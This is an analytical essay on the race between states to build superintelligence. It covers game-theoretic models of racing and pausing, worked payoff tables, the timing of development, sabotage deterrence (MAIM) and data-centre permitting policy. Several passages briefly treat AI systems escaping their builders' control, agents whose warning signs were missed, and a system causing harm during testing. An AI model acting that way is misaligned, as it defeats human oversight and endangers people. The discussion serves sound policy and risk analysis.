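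Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Overtaking isn't worth the risk if the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

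With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information about where they stand can increase the risk. Roughly, a team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for every situation, including those in which it is far ahead and gains nothing from extra risk. If it knows how close its rivals are, it can take risks exactly when they improve its chance of winning.

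However, full information can be safer than private information when skill (μ) matters little and enmity (e) is low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the danger is 67% when each team knows every team's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the danger slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

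The model gives some support to advocates of an American lead. A leader that is ahead by at least e takes every precaution, much as Amodei claims a country with a comfortable lead would. But the leader in the model knows how large a lead is enough, unlike the people Qian interviewed in Washington. The model also gives a reason to be careful about calling a rival's victory intolerable, because e rises if people believe it. And none of the teams can decline to build, which is the option that matters most to opponents of a race.

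### Two states and a shared danger

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choice between competing and holding back, starting with a single round between the United States and China. In this round, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

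Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because players who meet again can punish cheating. AGI may be different because it arrives only once, and whoever gets it first may have little to fear from the next round.

Root finds that only the dangers in his last addition could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. These dangers build up and threaten both countries, and they include misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others.

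In another RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out how large a shared danger has to be to outweigh the gain from accelerating. In their model, two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, so accelerating alone is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). But if either country accelerates, both share the resulting harm.

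If the gain is larger than the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other and both prefer mutual caution. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A shared cost of 1 then makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 2 makes it a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable.

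The shared danger can deter a country only from accelerating first. Once its rival has accelerated, a country faces the same danger whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too, however great the danger. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers are more dangerous than one, for instance because each pushes the other to skip tests, a country can reduce the danger by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

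Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that normal development is more rewarding than accelerating until then. If acceleration brings in more money during the wait, as developers' revenues suggest it might, the wait makes cooperation harder.

### A worked example

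The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Country A leads in AI and country B is behind. Each values its own controlled success at 1, the other's at v, and a catastrophe at 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe and p is a country's chance of being first, the expected value of an outcome to that country is

(1 − c)(p + (1 − p)v).

Take v = 0.5, so that each country considers the other's success half as good as its own. Each country can race or slow down, and slowing down means building superintelligence later and more carefully.

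| What they do | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that A is first | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 80% | 0.720 | 0.480 |
| Only B races | 10% | 40% | 0.630 | 0.720 |
| Both slow down | 5% | 80% | 0.855 | 0.570 |
| Only A races | 10% | 95% | 0.878 | 0.473 |

In the top row, for example, A gets 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72. If B races, A does better by racing too (0.72 against 0.63). If B slows down, A still does slightly better by racing (0.878 against 0.855). The same is true of B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

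The result depends on how bad a rival's success would be. If v is above about 0.74, A should slow down whether B races or slows down, because avoiding a catastrophe matters more to A than avoiding second place. Under these assumptions, an American government that thought a Chinese superintelligence would be three-quarters as good as its own would have no reason to race.

B might not follow, because at v = 0.75 it gets 0.81 by racing while A slows down and only 0.76 if both slow down. The country that is behind has more to gain, because racing alone raises its chance of being first from 20% to 60%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the term "Subversion" for the outcome where the leader pauses for its own good and the laggard races. In their model, a country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after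 pausing has none. When the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even if its rival races. If one country has a moderate lead, only the leader pauses in a range between these two cases.

The paper argues that a ban on developing superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. It is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. Its assumption that pausing removes all the danger also favours its conclusion.

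If v stays at 0.5 and the danger from a single racer rises above about 12%, country A comes to prefer mutual slowing to racing alone. It would still rather race than be the only one to slow down, so its problem becomes one of trust. It would keep an agreement to slow down if it were confident that B would too.

B, the laggard, is still tempted to race alone. At v = 0.5, it would prefer mutual slowing only if the danger from a single racer exceeded about 29%. An agreement therefore has to deal mainly with the laggard's temptation. Suppose the danger from a single racer is 13%, and inspections would catch B early enough that racing alone raised its chance of being first only to 30%. B would then get 0.566 by cheating and 0.57 by keeping the agreement. A would slow down in any case, because it would lose so little if B cheated.

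### Which facts decide the policy

Four of the guesses in the example can each change what A should do. In each row, the other numbers stay as they were.

| Disputed fact | In the example | What would change A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a rival's success | 0.5 | Above 0.74, slow down whatever B does |
| Danger from a single racer | 10% | Above 12%, slow down if B does |
| Danger when both race | 20% | Above 30%, slow down if B races |
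| A's chance of being first after slowing alone | 40% | Above 60%, slow down if B races |

People who disagree about racing often disagree about one of these facts without saying so. Amodei thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad (a low v). He also thinks Chinese projects would be careless, which would make slowing alone more dangerous than the example assumes. If China racing alone were as dangerous as both countries racing, slowing alone would be worth only 0.56 to the United States.

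Of the unknowns in this decision, researchers can do most to settle how likely the United States is to still be first if it slows down alone. That chance depends on how large the American lead is, how much of China's progress relies on copying, and how far the chip controls hold Chinese developers back. People who believe the controls are working should be more willing to slow down, because they have reason to think the United States would keep its lead.

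The danger estimates are much harder to improve. The difference between 10% and 13% determines whether A faces a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust, but the AI researchers surveyed gave widely varying answers to a less specific question. No one can estimate the danger precisely enough to know which game a government is in.

It also matters whether the countries would slow down or stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes that nobody gets superintelligence if both countries hold back. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither country loses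 if both hold back. In the worked example, someone still builds superintelligence after both slow down, so A has to worry about being second even if B keeps the agreement.

### The price of waiting

The only drawback of slowing down considered so far is that a country loses its place in the race. But if superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, some people would die because it came too late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

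Bostrom's models count only the interests of people who already exist. They allow for progress in safety, a better quality of life after superintelligence arrives, and people caring less about the distant future. He concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to move even faster.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. Then, as a rough calculation, a year's delay would mean that 0.75% of the people now alive lose their chance of a much longer life, whereas in a catastrophe everyone would lose it. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. This depends more on how quickly safety research reduces the danger than on how large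 the danger is. If the danger is 20% and no amount of research will reduce it, waiting only adds deaths, but if it is 5% and falling by two points a year, it is better to wait.

Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's advice for many of the cases he studied: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That means developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This makes sense if researchers learn most about safety from the finished system. But a country would have to pause when its rival was closest to overtaking it. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

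In the worked example, mutual slowing is worth 0.855 to A and a mutual race 0.72, so delay would have to destroy about 16% of the value of slowing before both countries were better off racing. At a loss of 0.75% a year, that would take more than 20 years. But even a shorter delay makes cheating more tempting. If slowing down took four years longer and destroyed 3% of the value, the danger from a single racer would have to exceed about 15%, up from 12%, before A preferred mutual slowing to racing alone.

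Delay would also reduce economic growth. If superintelligence doubled growth from 3% to 6% a year, getting it five years later would leave output permanently about 13% lower. That is a large loss, but a 13% chance of losing everything would be much worse.

In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that his analysis sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk from an impersonal point of view. Anyone who also counts the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from living has much more reason to wait.

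The harm caused by delay is also a poor argument for beating China. A cure saves lives whoever discovers it, as long as it spreads to other countries. If Americans expected to benefit from Chinese medical discoveries, a Chinese success would be worth more to them, which would raise v and weaken the case for racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should oppose a race. They assume, as advocates of racing must, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then describe three dangers a state would have to get past to win.

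One risk is war, since a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Another is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would be extremely dangerous if it escaped its builders' control. Katzke and Futerman also think an escape is more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A rapid jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control.

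Finally, even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power at home, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. They believe verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. A project to build superintelligence would also be easier to monitor than AI in general, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy.

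The argument is strongest against people who promise total victory, because they rely most on a decisive advantage. The concentration of power at home also matters, and the worked example can include it. If it lowered the value of A's success from 1 to below about 0.76, while B's success was still worth 0.5 to A, racing alone would no longer be better for A than mutual slowing.

But a decisive advantage also makes defeat worse and racing more tempting. If defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, v is 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.855 to A, and mutual slowing 0.76. The danger from a single racer has to exceed 20%, up from 12%, before the problem becomes one of trust. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they haven't shown that the danger is high enough.

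In their own example, however, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, a state concerned with its survival will build. It would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so it would need to be more than 90% confident that China would comply.

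Whether weak verification would be enough depends on the payoffs. In the table that Katzke and Futerman use to illustrate a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. The worked example, with the danger from a single racer at 15%, is also a trust dilemma, but A needs to be about 83% confident that the other state will cooperate.

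Sarah Kreps, in a paper collected by Perry World House, argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. If uncertainty makes rivals nervous, a long slowdown would extend the dangerous period. In Armstrong's model, however, teams that know their position in the race tend to take more risks. Better information might calm governments that fear a surprise attack but also push close competitors to cut corners, so its net effect is unclear.

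The Manhattan Trap makes a good case that winning the race is worth less than it seems and that an agreement would be worth a lot. It doesn't show that racing is always self-defeating, because a state can still rationally race if it sees little danger of losing control and expects its rival to cheat.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models oversimplify the choice. A government can also race on chips while holding back on automated AI research, or keep developing while spending far more on safety. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a model with an option between racing and pausing might show that option to be best in a narrow range of conditions. Their model also ends when someone builds superintelligence. But the loser might carry on and build a second, less safe one, so even a careful winner could not rule out a catastrophe.

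The two sides may also disagree about the facts. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. If Washington believes the danger is 20% and Beijing believes it is 2%, Washington may think the problem is trust while Beijing thinks the race is worth winning. American evidence about loss of control would then be worth sharing with China, even though it might reveal something about American AI systems. An early accident could have a similar effect. Abraham's team notes that a public backlash to minor accidents might slow down a country that had tried to go faster, and the country would then gain less from racing than it does in the models.

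Each state's choice also depends on several actors whose interests can differ. American companies decide most of what they build, and they compete with one another as well as with China. A company may race when its government would prefer to slow down, because the company gains the profits from being first but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Presidents face elections, so they may care more about being ahead this year than about a danger that might appear after they leave office. Even if the best choice for the country were clear, the government would need a way to make companies follow it.

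## Sabotage and deterrence between rival states

A state that falls behind in a race can try to speed up, or it can attack the leader's project. Root's model allows for such attacks, and in its simplest version the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Seriously trying to build superintelligence could therefore endanger a state well before anyone knows whether the system will work.

### Why a lagging state might attack

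A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose China believes that in two years an American superintelligence will be able to disable its nuclear forces. Today China could still damage the project and deter the United States from hitting back too hard. In two years it might be able to do neither, so even an attack that led to very heavy losses could look better than waiting.

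American promises would do little to reassure China. States usually keep promises because breaking them has consequences, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those consequences. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any successor that lacked this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. China would also need to know that the AI would obey, which not even its developers can verify yet.

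Loss of control gives China another motive for sabotage, because an escaped American system could harm China as much as an obedient one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that this risk would worry American allies too.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the military fear is exaggerated. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear state, he says, because a huge number of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks or pick its plans by tossing a coin. If missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and he takes no position on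 the threat from AI systems acting on their own. But if he is right about the rest, China could come second in the race to superintelligence and still be too dangerous to invade.

However, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. If the Chinese government expected to lose its deterrent, it would have the same reason to attack even if it were wrong.

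China might also see no need to attack, because it could expect to catch up quickly or could steal the model instead. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal it if it wanted to. Better security at American companies therefore protects the lead but also removes one of China's alternatives to sabotage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. Their reasoning has five steps:

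1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate everyone else.
2. It would most likely get there through fully autonomous AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.
3. Rivals would see this coming and treat it as a threat to their survival, whether or not the leader kept control of its AI.
4. They could do something about it, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with poor security.
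5. Each state would therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and would hold back.

They named the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state would begin with espionage, move on to covert operations that spoil a rival's training runs, and physically attack data centres only if those failed. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions goes further. It starts with cyberattacks and escalates to hired saboteurs, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and finally a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across much of the country.

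Two other policies accompany deterrence. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. States would track advanced chips and protect the files that contain a trained model, while companies would screen for malicious users, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. Competitiveness means staying strong without seeking dominance, for example by adopting AI in the armed forces and securing chip supplies.

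These policies partly conflict. A company that secured its models against theft would also shut out the foreign spies whose reports are supposed to reassure the rival. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and smaller states to break in.

Delaney separates two claims that readers often confuse: that states will sabotage each other's projects, and that governments should make this arrangement more stable because it is the safest way to develop superintelligence. Someone can accept the prediction and see it as a reason for alarm.

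MAIM also has to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, lists a clearly communicated red line, a credible threat, and consequences that make crossing the line unattractive. It concludes that the original proposal falls short. In practice, rivals must be able to see each other's projects and sabotage them effectively, agree roughly on what is intolerable, and keep any fighting from becoming a war.

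### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing. The same chips could answer customers' questions one day and run automated research the next. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks outside signals alone probably can't distinguish authorised from unauthorised computing.

Spies inside the company would learn more, but even insiders can be mistaken. OpenAI, for example, missed warning signs about its own agents in 2026. In the exercise that Predd and colleagues described, the players had trouble knowing what to believe. A government would need much better information than that to justify bombing a data centre.

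In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) concluded that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that misperceptions would be likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections to improve visibility. They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM, but their reply also means that the stable form of MAIM depends on inspections that the rivals have not yet agreed to.

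Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the main red line. Developers are more likely to approach this line gradually than to cross it on a particular day. OpenAI's researchers already claim to get several days of machine work for each day of their own, and each further step could look like an ordinary gain in productivity. Delaney calls this salami-slicing, because no single step is large enough to justify an attack. One critic, David Abecassis, has the opposite worry, that autonomous research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months or years.

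They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good argument against demanding a numerical threshold. But everybody would notice an attack that took down the power grid, even if they disagreed about the right response. With automated research, the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened.

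### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This limit would matter if the aim were to destroy a whole industry, but an attacker trying to delay one leading project might only need to damage its power supply or corrupt its training data. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and Delaney thinks the claim alone might make the Pentagon afraid to use the model. A targeted project could move underground or spread its training over many sites, but this would take time and money.

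Even effective sabotage might not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. If a hypothetical project costs $100 billion and success would be worth $1 trillion, it is worth attempting as long as its chance of success is above 10%. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter the state, unless the attempt also brought another penalty.

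Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals threatened the riskiest ones most severely. And if it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the scheme's aim from preventing a bid for superintelligence to delaying it. Revealing those intentions is also dangerous, because a government now sure of its rival's hostility may decide to attack in earnest.

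Controlling escalation is the most important condition, since failure could mean nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning and leaves time to negotiate. They also argue that MAIM works without attribution, since sabotage can make a project fail whether or not its owner knows who did it. It is difficult to have both advantages at once, because the owner of a project slowed by an anonymous attack may not know whose red line the project crossed and may blame the wrong country.

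Delaney estimated the probability of each step in this sequence, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM works roughly as its proponents predict. The same numbers also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage causes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who recommends MAIM because it has a 25% chance of working also has to accept a roughly 17% chance of this outcome.

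Delaney suggests building data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. That would help, although a distant data centre may still run services that hospitals and banks depend on.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

MAIM takes its name and some of its appeal from nuclear deterrence, which has so far kept the great powers from fighting each other directly, but the two arrangements differ in most details.

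| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks threatening |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What makes the threat credible | Weapons that would survive a first strike | Data centres that stay vulnerable |
| Effect of hardening the likely targets | More stability, because striking first gains less | Less deterrence, because sabotage may fail |
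| Need to identify the attacker | Essential for retaliation | Unnecessary for stopping a project, but important for avoiding a wider war |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until verified agreements replace it |

Mazarr's main objection, in the fourth row, is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace between the nuclear powers rested on neither being able to gain by striking first, but MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He also thinks the threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could prevent the attack.

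Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison a teaching aid and say that critics judge MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China, Russia and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not, so attacking any of them would be much riskier.

### Surviving the race

Mueller's paper for Perry World House describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or give the rival reasons to prefer peace. MAIM requires states to give up much of the first approach, while two newer proposals from RAND researchers focus on it.

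Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make sure it can survive the AI race, however it unfolds, rather than try to win it or slow it down. They recommend making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not halt American progress, and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Under this strategy, a country that came second would still have a working economy, a defence and time to decide what to do next. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a resilient country could lose the initial race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

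Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, shares this emphasis and adds diplomacy. It has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
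- The United States would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- Society as a whole would become harder to hurt, through dispersed and better-defended data centres, stronger cybersecurity, disaster planning and practice in running essential services when systems fail.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one side total power or give the other a reason to panic. He was more worried about a growing series of accidents and attacks, and he thought the first might come within months. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event he meant. Such slow, uneven progress looks less likely if AI research is speeding itself up, as Amodei believes. Promises not to attack are also weakest when a state most fears for its survival, and Mazarr admits that promises alone would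 not be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavy fortification would make things worse, because a rival that can neither see into a project nor disrupt it may panic. This is a serious objection to hiding and hardening the most advanced training projects, but a weak objection to repairing hospital networks or protecting the power grid, since neither helps a state dominate others. A government could start on hospitals and the grid immediately and decide later how far to fortify its data centres.

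Neither RAND proposal solves the problem of loss of control. Backup systems and dispersed data centres would limit the damage from a moderately dangerous AI, but they might be useless against a superintelligence. If the rival's project is likely to escape its makers' control, a state may still have to slow that project down to survive.

### What an open bid would invite

Rival states would watch each other's data centres even if nobody announced anything. A large cluster of chips normally has an innocent explanation, such as serving customers, but once a government has declared that it intends to build superintelligence before anyone else, the same cluster looks like part of that plan. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, although they concede that few people see it that way yet.

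The United States has described its AI goals in confusing terms. When President Trump promises to lead the world in "Super Intelligence", Chinese officials can look up the order and see that the term covers AI in general. But they can also read his earlier orders about "dominance", and in a crisis they may not assume the more harmless meaning. Even if the American government wants only general leadership in AI, this language exposes it to some of the risk that an actual bid for superintelligence would bring.

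A state project would probably provoke rivals more than the other three aims would, because its purpose would be plain, a government would own it, and pooling the best chips and researchers would give an attacker fewer targets to hit. Keeping it secret would be no safer, because a rival that discovered it late would have less time to negotiate and more reason to assume the worst. A government that pursued superintelligence would do better to say so and to state what it would not do with the result, though China would have little reason to rely on that statement.

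A Chinese missile strike on American data centres remains unlikely, since China would expect fierce retaliation. Espionage and cyberattacks are much more likely, and they would be enough to reduce the value of America's lead. The danger would be greatest during a war over Taiwan, when, as Delaney notes, attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish. A government could prepare by hardening its projects against attack before it declared that it was pursuing superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that this would take significant time and effort and make the projects much less competitive, so the government would have to give up part of its lead to protect the rest.

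## Deregulation as a way to go faster

Federal money adds little to what American companies already spend on AI, so a government that wants them to go faster tends to look for rules to remove. The argument is that rules slow down building, and the country that builds more slowly loses the race. But a rule affects the race only if it delays something developers are waiting for, and only if the delay is noticeable compared with the lead. Even then, the government has to weigh the time it gains against the harm the rule prevented.

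Rules on construction decide where a company may put a data centre, what its power plant may emit and who can sue to stop it. Rules on models decide what a developer must test, publish or report about its AI. Evidence that one kind of rule causes delays doesn't show that the other does. A year's wait for a wetland permit, for example, isn't evidence of how long it takes to report a safety incident. The harms differ too, since a badly sited power plant pollutes the area around it, while a badly tested AI agent may attack companies on another continent. A government could reasonably relax its rules on construction and tighten its rules on models.

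### Executive Order 14318

President Trump signed his main order on construction, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. It also covers what those data centres depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chips, as well as the factories that make these things.

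A project qualifies under the order if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Because the order defines a data centre as a facility requiring more than 100 megawatts, every such data centre meets the load test. The $500 million test matters only for supporting projects, such as a pipeline or a turbine factory.

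The Commerce Department must set up financial support for qualifying projects. This support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). The order does not set an amount, and any spending depends on money from Congress.

Most of the order deals with environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. A categorical exclusion lets agencies skip the full study for a class of actions that normally do little harm, and the order directs agencies to find or create exclusions that would help data centres. The order also presumes that federal aid doesn't trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. A company building a $1 billion plant could therefore receive $499 million in federal aid without the aid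 triggering a review, although a federal permit might still require one.

Projects can also get a faster timetable under FAST-41, a 2015 law. According to Grist's *How Trump plans to fast-track mining in Montana*, a "covered" project gets a coordinator and deadlines that agencies must meet, while a "transparency" project only has its documents collected in one place. The Environmental Protection Agency must help by changing its air, water and toxic-waste rules. Wildlife officials must assess ten years of typical construction work at once instead of assessing each project separately.

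Finally, the Interior and Energy departments must offer sites on federal land, and the Pentagon may lease land on military bases.

### The order it replaced

Executive Order 14318 revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed six days before he left office in January 2025. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI and offered federal land, but he asked for more in return.

| | Biden's order (14141) | Trump's order (14318) |
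|---|---|---|
| Land | At least three sites each from the Pentagon and the Energy Department | Sites from the Interior and Energy departments and military bases |
| Power | Developers must add enough clean power to match their use | Favours gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, with no clean-power condition |
| Cost | Developers pay | Developers pay, with possible federal support |
| Models | Developers must cooperate on security and on evaluating their models' risks | No condition |
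| Timetable | Full operation by the end of 2027 | None |

The clean-power condition could have slowed construction, because a developer would have needed more equipment and grid connections. The condition on models would hardly have slowed it, since a developer can arrange an evaluation during construction. By dropping the condition on models, the government gained little speed and gave up a way to get safety commitments from companies that want its land.

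Neither order ran long enough to show how well its approach works. Biden's lasted about six months.

### Permits, power and neighbours

The visible results of Trump's order are still mostly plans. One of the largest is for an AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. In July 2026 the Department of Energy promised about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones there (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus with its own two gigawatts of gas-fired power, all privately financed. The developers plan to build it in phases, with a target of 2032.

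The Bureau of Land Management is also considering 12 data centres on 17,600 acres in six western states, according to The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands* (2026). Local leaders said they had not heard of the proposal.

A campus that opens in the early 2030s will do nothing for the American lead in 2027, but it could matter a lot if the competition lasts for decades or if superintelligence takes longer than the labs expect. So people who expect the race to end in three years have the least reason to support this kind of deregulation, although they often do.

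A lack of power, rather than permits, seems to hold up most sites. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* estimated what it would cost to power a one-gigawatt data centre at 31 candidate sites. Nearly all the federal sites lacked the generating capacity, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data centre itself. The paper calls energy availability a binding constraint, meaning that more land alone would not get more data centres running.

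Whether a faster permit helps depends on what else a project is waiting for. Suppose a permit takes 18 months and turbines take 36 months to arrive. If the company can order the turbines on the first day, halving the permit time saves no time overall, because the project would have no power until month 36 anyway. If its lenders won't pay for turbines until it has the permit, the same reform brings the opening forward by nine months, from month 54 to month 45.

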